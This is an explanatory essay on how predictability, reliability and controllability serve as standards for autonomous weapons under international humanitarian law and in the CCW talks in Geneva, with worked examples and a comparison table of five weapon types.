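# Predictability and controllability as standards for autonomous weapons: how much is required, and of what type

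## Autonomous weapons and the question of how much control, and of what type

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Navies have had such weapons for decades, to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer ones fly over land searching for targets. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), to discuss whether and how to limit these weapons.

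Two tests of an acceptable weapon come up repeatedly in those talks. Predictability is how well people can foresee what a weapon will do and what effects it will have. Controllability is how well people can direct, limit, correct and stop it. Nearly every government now accepts that people must keep some control over autonomous weapons. Governments disagree about how much control is enough and what type counts, and in particular about whether foreseeing a weapon's behaviour is itself a form of control.

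### From activation to attack

A person activates the weapon, usually after setting limits on where and for how long it may operate. The weapon then uses a target profile, the set of sensed characteristics that make it treat something as a target, such as a radar signal on a certain frequency or the heat and outline of a tank. Software compares sensor data with the profile, and if the match is close enough, the weapon fires or dives at the target.

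*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) is a joint study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. According to the study, the core problem is that something in the environment triggers the weapon, so the person who activated it neither knows nor chooses exactly what it will strike, or when or where. By contrast, someone firing a rifle has picked the target before pulling the trigger.

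How much the user knows in advance depends on the weapon. The US Navy has carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, since about 1980 as a last defence against missiles. In its automatic mode, the radar detects fast objects closing on the ship, a computer identifies the threats, and the gun fires, all within seconds. The crew cannot say beforehand which missile it will hit, but they know almost everything else. The gun never leaves their ship, its range is short, few things at sea move like an anti-ship missile, and an operator can hold its fire. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, recommended studying the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence because they had caused so little concern.

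A loitering munition leaves far more open about where, when and what it will strike. It is a small aircraft with a warhead that can circle over a wide area until its sensors find something that fits its target profile, and then dive on it. The Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radars, was already in service when UNIDIR wrote, and no human approved its specific targets.

The Russian Molniya attack drone is a cruder and more recent example. On 6 July 2026 drones struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises what Ukrainian drone experts, officials and forensic investigators told The New York Times about the wreckage of Molniyas that hit the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and each carried a minicomputer costing a few hundred dollars. The investigators believe that an operator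 programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where software picks the final target, perhaps a propane tank, from the kinds of object it has learned to recognise. This is one side's reading of wreckage and code. If it is right, the operator chose the place but not the object, and nobody could call the drone back after launch.

Soldiers and engineers often classify weapons by the human's role in "the loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With humans out of the loop, nobody supervises or intervenes after activation. A Phalanx in automatic mode with its crew watching has a human on the loop, while the Molniya, according to the Ukrainian account, operates with humans out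 of the loop. Until this year, the drones that Russia and Ukraine used at scale kept a human in the loop. An operator chose the target, and machine vision took over only in the final stretch to keep the drone locked on to it.

The "loop" is a convenient image for human control, but not a very informative one. A supervisor with two seconds to react and a blurred picture counts as "on the loop", as does one with ten minutes and a clear view. The image also leaves out limits that people set before launch, such as a short operating time or confinement to an empty area of sea.

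### What the law asks of people who attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Its duties fall on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, not on the machine.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only against military objectives and combatants, and against civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. An object's status can therefore change. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. Distinction also prohibits indiscriminate attacks,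 including those with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. No formula converts one into the other, so someone has to judge whether the harm is excessive.

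Attackers must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. Verification concerns the particular target under attack. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* notes that knowing mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the vehicle a sensor has just detected is a launcher and not an ice-cream van. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, concludes that a user cannot complete this duty when activating the weapon, because there is not yet a particular vehicle to verify.

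Finally, legal review takes place long before any attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The obligation binds states that have joined the protocol. Türkiye, which has not, said for the record in Geneva in September 2026 that each state conducts such reviews according to its own obligations.

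### Geneva and the rule of consensus

The CCW is a framework treaty. Most of its substance is in five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, and supporters of new rules on autonomous weapons have long hoped for a sixth. The treaty's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on the subject in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In practice, the group is made up of government delegations. Since 2024 its task has been to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which means drafting the content while leaving open whether it will become law. The chair's successive drafts are known as the rolling text.

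Consensus here means that a single objection stops a decision. Its advantage is that any text that gets through has the assent of the countries that build these weapons, but any of those countries can also weaken the text before agreeing to it. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the GGE adopted its report on 4 September 2026 and that the Dutch foreign minister, whose country led the talks, announced that 128 countries had agreed to it.

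The CCW's review conference in November went less well. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia refused the word "negotiate", and the states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold writes for a newsletter that favours a treaty, but CNA's news report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. It adds that the legal force of any future measures remains undecided.

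Paragraph 25 of the September report contains an agreed characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Such a system consists of at least one weapon and technological components "operating together", and can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Delegations have argued over nearly every phrase of this characterisation. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, shows that they still disagreed in September 2025 about what "lethal" should cover. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair read out the group's understanding of the paragraph a year later, just before adoption. Under that understanding, a system's capabilities matter, not its intended purpose. A gun built to shoot down missiles could therefore fall under the characterisation if it can also kill people.

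The chair also distinguished between two ways of selecting targets. If the people planning an attack pick out a group of targets themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, that is a "specific group of targets". If they name only a category and the system determines which objects within it to engage, the system remains an autonomous weapon.

The international lawyer Aurel Sari doubts that the wording settles as much as it seems to. His EJIL: Talk! post, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), starts from the words "operating together". In their place, the December version of the *Rolling text* (2025) by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) had "a functionally integrated combination". The requirement of functional integration excluded equipment that merely helps. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but it is not part of the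 weapon, because the battery can fire without it.

The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same thing. Sari is not convinced. He describes a network in which one sensor finds a candidate target, another node confirms it and a third fires, with the roles changing from one engagement to the next. Nobody could then say in advance which pieces make up "the weapon". He adds that the word "capable" might cover any asset that could feed such a network and oblige states to legally review it. Uncertainty about what makes up the weapon complicates testing for predictability or controllability, because a tester needs to know what to test.

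### From "whether" to "how much" and "what type"

Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty provision on weapon reviews, coined the best-known phrase in the debate, "meaningful human control", in a 2013 commentary on British policy on unmanned systems. It asked for such control over individual attacks. As UNIDIR observed a year later, the phrase soon began to circulate without the reference to individual attacks, and people went on to speak of meaningful human control over weapon systems, or over their critical functions. These demands differ from the original, because a commander who has tested a weapon thoroughly and decides when to release it may well have control over the system without controlling each attack it makes.

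Its vagueness probably helped the phrase spread. Many states welcomed it at a CCW meeting in May 2014, while others thought it needed more work. The United States and Britain already had their own formulas. A 2012 Pentagon directive required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and British policy was that the operation of weapons would always be under human control.

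By 2019 few delegations argued that humans could be removed entirely. That year the GGE affirmed eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. The group admitted in the same report that it still had to clarify the "type and degree of human–machine interaction" this required. Boulanin and colleagues adopted the wording in 2020 for the central question of the SIPRI and ICRC study: what type and degree of human control does the use of these weapons require in practice?

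The study proposed combining three types of control. Users can restrict the weapon itself, by limiting its targets and the area and time in which it operates, and by having a way to switch it off. They can control its surroundings, for instance by using it only where there are no civilians. They can also supervise it and intervene. Users need enough control to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in an attack and to limit them as IHL requires, a general standard to which the study attached no number.

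Governments have still not agreed on how much control to require, or of what type. At the GGE's session of March 2026, several states pressed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control" across a weapon's whole life cycle. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the United States would not accept fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations. In September, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

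Predictability and controllability became alternative answers because people meant different things by control. UNIDIR described the split as early as 2014. For some, control meant an operator who monitors the weapon and makes every critical decision, while others thought that people could exercise control through design, by making sure that the weapon works reliably and predictably. Both views respond to the legal need for attackers to be able to limit the effects of their weapons, either by knowing beforehand what a weapon will do or by staying able to intervene as it does it. Armed forces want autonomy most where intervention is hardest, when an enemy jams the radio link or the fighting moves faster than an operator can follow, and predictability is easier to promise than intervention in those conditions. The case for having someone who can stop the weapon is strongest where the surroundings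 change after launch, because predictability is weakest there. A weapon can do exactly what its designers expected and still produce a result that nobody foresaw. The draft that the GGE took into its last session included requirements both for human judgement and control and for adequately predictable and reliable targeting functions. The ICRC urged states to keep the two together, arguing that human control over a weapon means little if its targeting is not predictable.

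## Telling predictability, reliability and controllability apart

Predictability, reliability and controllability are different properties, though people often use "predictable" and "reliable" interchangeably. A weapon can have any one of the three and lack the other two.

### Reliability

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a given time under stated conditions. If T is the moment of the first failure, engineers write

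R(t) = P(T > t | stated conditions)

for the probability that the system is still working at time t. If failures come at a constant average rate λ, this becomes R(t) = e^(−λt). Suppose the engine of a loitering munition fails on average once in every 100 hours of flight. The chance that it lasts a two-hour mission is then e^(−0.02), or about 98%. A fuze works only once, so time drops out, and its reliability is the share of fuzes that go off when they should.

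A reliability figure depends heavily on how the designers define the weapon's function. If they define it as diving on any radar that transmits on a certain frequency, a munition that dives on a civilian radar using that frequency has performed its function perfectly. The figure depends just as much on the test conditions, so a result from a desert test range does not show how reliable the munition would be in a foggy port.

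The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) describes reliability as a measure of how often a system fails. It also counts "unintended effects" against reliability, which makes the definition less clear. When a farmer sets off a mine, the soldiers who laid it may not have intended that, but the mine has not malfunctioned. It is clearer to treat the unintended effects of a working weapon as a matter of predictability.

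### Predictability

Foreseeing a weapon's behaviour and effects is also a matter of probability. Suppose a user u forecasts that the effects E of an attack in context C will fall within some range F. Predictability for that user is

P(E falls within F | C),

the probability that the forecast turns out right.

A weapon's predictability depends partly on who is predicting. If two officers each launch the same munition at the same hillside, but only one knows that refugees moved into the valley the day before, only that officer can foresee what the attack will do. Similarly, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that predictability in general is neither static nor universally measurable, because it depends on the surroundings and on how well the people involved can understand the system. The description "predictable" is therefore incomplete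 unless it specifies a user and a setting.

A vague forecast can satisfy the formula. A user who forecasts that a munition will hit "something within fifty kilometres, or nothing" will nearly always be right. A high probability is therefore useful only if the forecast is narrow enough for the decision at hand. For an attack, the user must be able to judge what the weapon will hit and how many civilians may be nearby. A standard of predictability should thus specify both how narrow the forecast must be and how likely it must be to come true.

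Users can often predict the limits of what a weapon might do much better than what it will do. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues note in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a system's hardware and software restrict its possible actions, which limits how unpredictable it can be. A small drone with a one-kilogram charge cannot flatten a city block, whatever its software does. Blanchard and colleagues treat predictability as a spectrum and doubt that any real weapon lies at either end.

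Much of the vocabulary comes from *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR study of military AI. The study starts from the idea that AI should do what people expect, for reasons people can understand. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs its function, judged from its design and tests. Operational predictability is how well people can foresee its actions and effects in a particular mission, with its terrain, people and enemy. A radar-hunting munition that dives on the right emitter in 99 of 100 trials is technically predictable. But if the enemy moved its radars last night and parked some of them next to clinics, the user still cannot say what the munition will destroy. Some operational unpredictability is unavoidable, since armed forces want autonomous weapons partly for situations they cannot map out beforehand.

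His other main term, understandability, concerns whether people can grasp how a system works and why it produces its outputs. This also varies from person to person, so an engineer may understand a seeker that the soldier who launches it does not.

The ICRC divides predictability differently. In the broad sense, it means knowing the outcome of activating a weapon in particular circumstances. In the narrow sense, it means knowing how the weapon carries out its task. The broad sense is close to Holland Michel's operational predictability, but the narrow sense is closer to what he calls understandability than to his technical predictability. For example, a neural network, software that learns patterns from examples, might recognise tanks correctly in test after test although nobody knows which features it relies on. It would be technically predictable but unpredictable in the ICRC's narrow sense.

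### Wallach's case for putting predictability first

The ethicist Wendell Wallach told CCW delegates in April 2016 that traditional engineering standards of reliability were no longer enough for increasingly autonomous machines. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (Wallach, 2016) defines a weapon as predictable if, within the limits of the tasks it was designed for, it behaves as anticipated and yields the intended result. Only a law of physics is absolutely predictable, while the predictability of anything else is a matter of degree and can in theory be expressed as a probability.

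He argues that engineers can establish the reliability of automated weapons with some certainty from tests and field experience, but he regards autonomous systems as complex adaptive systems, in which many interacting parts occasionally produce behaviour that nobody expected. Some surprises arise because people make mistakes, leave flaws in the design, misjudge the likelihood of rare events or fail to imagine an event at all. Others are what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", disasters in which no one does anything wrong. Only exhaustive testing could rule out such surprises, and it is very expensive or impossible for a complex system. Every software fix can change the system's behaviour and require another round of tests, and a system that keeps learning changes faster than anyone could retest it.

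His most useful reason for separating the properties is that one can improve while another gets worse. Machine learning can make a weapon more accurate at particular tasks while making its overall performance harder to predict.

Wallach's article *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Communications of the ACM, develops the argument with an example from December 1999. A Global Hawk surveillance drone landed successfully but then veered off the runway into the desert, where its nose collapsed, at a cost of $5.3 million. Wallach attributes the accident to operators who misunderstood what the system was trying to do. Nobody could have foreseen that misunderstanding from the failure rate of the drone's components.

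Wallach is right that reliability is not enough, but his definition of predictability includes part of reliability. If one in ten munitions of a given type fails to explode, the type falls short by his measure one time in ten, because the intended result does not occur. Yet a user who knows the rate can forecast the outcome of a barrage rather well. If 100 are fired and they fail independently, the user should expect ten duds, with a probability of about 97% that the number will be between 4 and 16. Wallach's definition partly measures whether a weapon does what its user wants. A forecast of what the weapon will do is a better basis for deciding on an attack, since a commander can plan around a known defect.

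### What people mean by control

To a control engineer, a system is controllable if some input can steer it from any starting state to any chosen state in finite time. Textbooks often describe a simple system by the equation

dx/dt = Ax + Bu,

where x is the state, u is the input, A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the input acts on it. With n state variables, the system is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. In other words, the input can reach every part of the state, directly or through the other parts. A drone moving along a straight line has two state variables, position and speed. Its motor acts directly only on the speed, but the speed changes the position, so the drone is controllable.

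This definition does not require the input to come from a person. It can come from an onboard computer, so a munition that can fly itself anywhere may be fully controllable in the engineer's sense even if no human can send it a signal. The definition also requires only that the system reach the desired state in finite time, which could be too slow for a commander who has four seconds.

In the weapons debate, by contrast, controllability is about what people can do, including setting limits before they activate a weapon. *Meaningful human command* (2023), for example, explores "advance control directives", which people would draw up before deploying an autonomous weapon and which are intended to keep moral and legal responsibility with them. Such limits are a form of control even if nobody can contact the weapon after launch.

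The other part is the power to intervene, which the ICRC says can take several forms. Under direct control, an operator works the machine constantly. Under shared control, the operator keeps some functions and the machine takes others, as with a remotely piloted armed drone that flies itself while a person does the targeting. Under supervisory control, a person "on the loop" oversees the machine and can step in. An autonomous weapon does its own targeting, so it allows only supervisory control. This depends on predictability, because a supervisor has to anticipate the machine and its surroundings to judge when to step in. The properties are logically separate, but in practice the loss of one can damage another.

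### Tracking and tracing

Writers on autonomous weapons disagree about how much live intervention control requires. Some critics of these weapons, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, hold that a human must make a decision about each attack close to the time it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that commanders can keep control without this if they follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before they release the weapon. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) agree with Roorda that the controller need not be close to the attack in space or time, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough and propose two conditions of their own.

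The condition they call tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They take the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander does not want to strike if children are present. A system tracks whether children are present if it would register them if they were there and would not if they were absent, and if this holds over a wide range of circumstances rather than by luck.

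An image classifier that had learned to tell wolves from huskies illustrates the difference. It did very well, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. It was reliable on photographs like those it had learned from, even though it was responding to the snow rather than to the wolves.

The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where nobody meets this condition. The programmers know the weapon's weaknesses but assume that commanders will allow for them. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because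 they have had too little training with it. The weapon is therefore outside meaningful human control, even though its programmers know its limits well.

On this account, a commander could control a weapon that nobody can recall. But the paper agrees with the critics that an autonomous robot that decides by itself to attack on an unstructured battlefield would not be under meaningful human control, because current robots cannot follow the reasoning that the law requires or adjust to everything that matters around them. More constrained uses might allow meaningful human control.

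The account leaves open whose reasons a system should track, and which ones. Later work by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio separates proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake now, from distal ones, which lie further from the action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can track the proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track the distal ones. For example, a munition might destroy exactly the vehicle it was sent to destroy, and so wreck the ceasefire its commander was trying to protect.

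Control of this type does not guarantee lawful conduct either. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under meaningful human control, which is why the commander is culpable. They also accept that people who agree on the tracking condition may disagree about which moral reasons are relevant, and therefore about whether a given system meets it. This makes the condition awkward for a weapons reviewer to use as a test. It also demands much more than an off-switch, because a system that tracks the relevant facts across many circumstances must already be fairly reliable and predictable.

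### Traceability and explainability

Traceability, which is different from tracing, is the ability to reconstruct afterwards how a system reached an output. A munition that transmits its sensor data and target matches until impact has good traceability, even if nobody involved in its design or use understood it beforehand. Explainability is the ability to tell the people responsible, in terms they can understand, why a system acted as it did. A log can show that the software matched a van to the profile of a launcher at 93% confidence without showing why.

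Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, groups explainability, understandability, predictability and reliability together as dimensions of transparency, which may help explain why people confuse them. She also describes how hard it is to explain neural networks. One method is to build a simpler model that imitates the network's outputs, such as a short decision tree, and explain that model instead. This provides what some scholars call "ersatz understanding", an approximation that may miss much of what happens inside the network.

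People disagree about whether users need explanations to predict what a weapon will do. The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks explanations are mainly useful to the engineers who build and repair a system. In his view, the soldiers who rely on it need to predict its behaviour, and they can learn to do so by training closely with it, even without a full explanation.

Article 36, the organisation behind "meaningful human control", links the concepts more closely. In the podcast *Predictability & understanding technology*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) argue that users must understand a system to predict it, and must be able to predict it to control it. Moyes wants users to be able to state the external conditions that will trigger the weapon, though he does not expect them to read the code. He does not think a weapon's makers have given a meaningful explanation if they can say only that it attacks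 "things that look like tanks", without knowing what the software treats as a tank.

The two positions are closer than they look. Experience with a system helps people predict how it will behave in similar conditions, but those predictions can fail when conditions change, as with the husky in the snow. A user who knows what triggers the weapon still has some basis for predicting its behavior then, while a user who has only seen it perform well does not.

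### Five weapons compared

The table applies the definitions to five simplified weapons. It assumes a trained user who knows the test results, and a shell aimed at a fixed military position. The scores are judgements about typical cases, not measurements.

| Weapon | Reliability | Predictability for the user | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | High: it nearly always explodes on impact. | High: the user chose the aim point and knows the usual spread and blast. | High before firing, none after: nobody can recall it. |
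| Anti-personnel landmine | High: it explodes whenever enough weight presses on it. | Low: nobody knows who will step on it, or when. | Low: the user chooses where to lay it, but cannot direct it afterwards. |
| Munition with a known 10% dud rate | Low: one in ten fails. | High for the attack itself, because the user can allow for the duds. Low for later harm, because nobody knows who will find them. | High before firing, none after, as with the shell. |
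| Radar-hunting loitering munition with an abort link | High: it finds radars of the right type and dives on them. | Low: the user does not know which radar it will attack, where or when. | High while the link works and someone has time to use it. Otherwise only the limits set before launch remain. |
| Weapon that learns in use | Unknown: the tests were of software that has since changed. | Low: even a user who understood it at launch may not understand it now. | Varies: limits and an off-switch can still work if learning cannot alter them. |

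The ICRC gives the landmine and the loitering munition as examples of weapons that can be reliable, and predictable in the narrow sense, but still have highly unpredictable consequences. The shell represents the conventional weapons that the drafters of IHL had in mind. According to *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, the drafters assumed that commanders would understand a weapon well enough to be held responsible for its misuse.

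Having one of the properties in the table does not imply having another. The landmine is reliable but unpredictable. The dud-prone munition is predictable even though it is unreliable. The shell is both predictable and reliable, but nobody can control it in flight. The loitering munition is unpredictable but can be controlled while its link works. A cheap drone that a pilot steers all the way to the target, but that crashes on every third flight, would be controllable but unreliable.

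### Where the debate mixes the properties up

Suppose a manufacturer reports that a seeker recognises its target 99 times in 100. That figure measures reliability, but it is little help in predicting what the weapon will hit. Similarly, a better fuze makes a landmine more certain to kill whoever steps on it, but no easier to predict who that will be. Someone worried about unpredictable effects would learn more by asking where the seeker will search and what else in that area resembles its target.

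The table also shows that the lack of a recall button cannot by itself be the objection to autonomous weapons. Nobody can recall a shell, and Wallach's article notes that military leaders have little or no ability to alter a cruise missile's impact once it is in the air. Wallach imagines a walking robot loaded with explosives and programmed to go to a military outpost and explode. While it is on its way, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital. The robot is reliable and its route is perfectly predictable, but the forecast of its effects was correct only for the conditions at launch. When a shell is in flight for less than a minute, those conditions have much less time to change.

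Some official definitions use predictability or controllability to decide what counts as autonomous. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes NATO's definition of an autonomous system, which follows "an optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action", whereas an automated system provides a predictable outcome. A weapon whose behaviour became fully predictable might therefore no longer count as autonomous. The paper also quotes a Dutch definition from 2017, in which a human deploys the weapon on the understanding that nobody can stop the attack once it is launched. Adding an abort link could take a weapon out of this category, even though it would select targets in the same way.

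In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) object to definitions that settle the argument in advance. Their main example is a definition that requires an autonomous system to keep learning in use. Such a system almost certainly could not undergo the testing that armed forces require before fielding a weapon, so every autonomous weapon would be unacceptable under this definition. Many existing weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, including mines, do not learn.

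Objections to weapons that learn in use concern different properties. Wallach objects that nobody can retest them, so any reliability figure goes out of date. Moyes is concerned with understanding and predictability, and objects that if the target profile changes after activation, the user cannot explain it in advance. An off-switch gives the user more control but answers neither objection. Freezing the software before launch would answer Wallach's objection, but it would answer Moyes's only if the user could also say what triggers the frozen version.

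## What the law of war already requires, and how earlier treaties set a threshold

The IHL rules on attacks govern what people may attack, how much civilian harm they may risk and what care they must take. They do not explicitly require predictability or controllability. A need for predictability follows fairly directly from these duties, because an attacker can hardly obey them without foreseeing roughly what a weapon will do. Whether they also require controllability depends largely on what is feasible at the time.

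The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper dated December 2025, is the most detailed recent attempt to work through the rules. The ICRC's interpretations carry weight but do not bind states, and the paper acknowledges that states disagree about which limits already follow from IHL.

### What the rules imply about predictability

IHL bans both indiscriminate attacks and weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which are those that nobody could aim and limit as the law requires even in the normal or expected circumstances of their use. An indiscriminate attack can involve a lawful weapon used in the wrong place. The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt relied on this difference in 2013, when he replied to a Human Rights Watch report against "killer robots". He argued that an autonomous weapon unable to meet the legal standards is already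 unlawful, while the rules on attacks cover misuse of one that can meet them.

Suppose a swarm of munitions recognises 95% of the rocket launchers it passes over and mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for launchers. Over a desert with 10 launchers and 20 lorries, it will strike nine or ten launchers and probably no lorries. Over a valley with 10 launchers and 1,000 lorries, it will strike about as many lorries as launchers. The error rates are the same in both places, but only the desert attack has much chance of being lawful. In a similar example, the ICRC says that activating a weapon against troop carriers is indiscriminate if the user can reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it, or does not know what else might trigger it.

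According to the ICRC, compliance depends on four aspects of the weapon's performance. The target profile must fit the legal definition of a military objective, the sensor must detect the right features, the software and fuse must respond correctly, and the munition must hit what the weapon has selected. If each step worked 98% of the time when the previous steps had worked, all four would work about 92% of the time, but the law sets no minimum success rate.

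In the ICRC's view, a weapon fails the test altogether if its design prevents users from understanding, predicting or explaining its output, because using it would be "tantamount to blind firing". This goes beyond the wording of the rule, which is about directing a weapon and limiting its effects. A user with long experience of a weapon might foresee what it will hit and what effects it will have without being able to explain a single output. The ICRC's better reason for demanding understanding is a practical one. The user of an autonomous weapon has to know whether darkness, rain or a decoy will mislead its sensors, just as someone who drops a laser-guided bomb has to know that smoke can block the laser.

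In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and Van Engers (2021) find that IHL does not regulate opaque AI directly, but that a model offering no interpretability at all makes it too hard to fulfil duties during development, before deployment and afterwards. This would still allow models that people can partly interpret, and they urge states to decide how much performance to give up for transparency.

The ICRC is less convincing on swarms and machine learning. It observes that the behaviour of a complex swarm can be predicted only as a probability distribution, doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects, and concludes that such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature. But gunners also know where a shell will land only as a probability distribution, so the test should be how wide the distribution is and how well the user knows it. The ICRC is right to worry about software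 that changes after activation, but its list of weapons likely to be unpredictable includes, without qualification, those that "incorporate machine learning". Read literally, this would cover an image recogniser that engineers trained, froze and tested for years.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the principle of distinction binds combatants, not their weapons, so critics misunderstand it when they reject autonomous weapons because the machines cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. A shell cannot tell them apart either, and is lawful because the gunner can. This reasoning applies to an autonomous weapon to the extent that its user knows what will be in the area when it strikes.

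This is why the ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The restriction makes the legality of a strike easier to predict, even without any improvement in the weapon, because the status of these objects rarely changes between activation and strike and few civilian objects resemble them. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, whereas one that targets utility trucks taken over by soldiers may well attack the same model of truck carrying a fleeing family.

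Compliance with the proportionality rule also depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee at the time, because the rule concerns the civilian harm that an attacker may *expect*. That harm includes reasonably foreseeable indirect effects, however far away or late they occur, such as a hospital losing power when a strike cuts a cable. Under proposed guiding principles published by E-International Relations, people are similarly responsible for unintended effects that were foreseeable.

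It might seem enough to average the harm over all the strikes a weapon might make:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ,

where pᵢ is the probability of strike i and hᵢ the number of civilians it would harm. Suppose a munition will attack one of ten radars, each equally likely. Nine stand alone, and the tenth is beside a clinic with 20 people inside. The average is two casualties, which a commander might accept for the loss of a radar. But one of the ten possible attacks would harm 20 people, and the average conceals it. The ICRC does not allow this averaging. In its view, users must make sure that "any and all possible strikes" would be lawful, wherever and whenever they occur while the weapon is active. The commander would have to keep the munition away from the clinic or not launch it.

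Several states maintain that attackers weighing military advantage against civilian harm should assess the advantage of the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this where the strikes serve a single larger objective. If munitions are used against radars to disable an air-defence system, for example, the user may count what each radar's destruction contributes to that result. Strikes that don't share an objective must each be justified by their own advantage.

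All of this depends on when an attack begins. The ICRC proposes that each engagement is a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. It reasons that people must make the legal assessment and can no longer do so once the weapon is selecting targets by itself. It cites in support the 1996 mines protocol, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine. On this reading, people must complete nearly all of the legal judgement by the time they activate the weapon, which requires a great deal of predictability. Sari's objection that nobody can verify a target before there is a particular target still applies. The ICRC answers that users can assess possible strikes in advance only if strict limits on targets, area and time keep the number of possibilities small.

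The phrase "any and all possible strikes" would rule out every weapon if read literally, since even a rifle bullet can ricochet. Elsewhere, the paper's standard is a "reasonable degree of certainty". The two are consistent if the user must consider every reasonably foreseeable kind of strike and be reasonably certain that each would be lawful, though IHL sets no numerical threshold for what counts as reasonable.

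### What the rules imply about control

The clearest basis for controllability is the duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The attacker must do everything feasible to call it off, and under IHL "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A gunner cannot cancel a shot once the shell has left the barrel, and breaks no rule by failing to do so. The duty therefore does not require that every weapon can be stopped after it is fired.

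Cancelling an attack is required only when it is feasible, but the ICRC's reading of the law stops attackers from exploiting this limit by choosing a weapon that nobody can contact. Attackers have a separate duty to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons, and the ICRC counts precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If two munitions would do the job equally well and only one has an abort link, the law may require the commander to use that one. But if the enemy is jamming every link in the area, the abort link may add nothing. The law thus requires commanders to compare the available weapons and methods, and this requirement does not imply a minimum level of control for all weapons.

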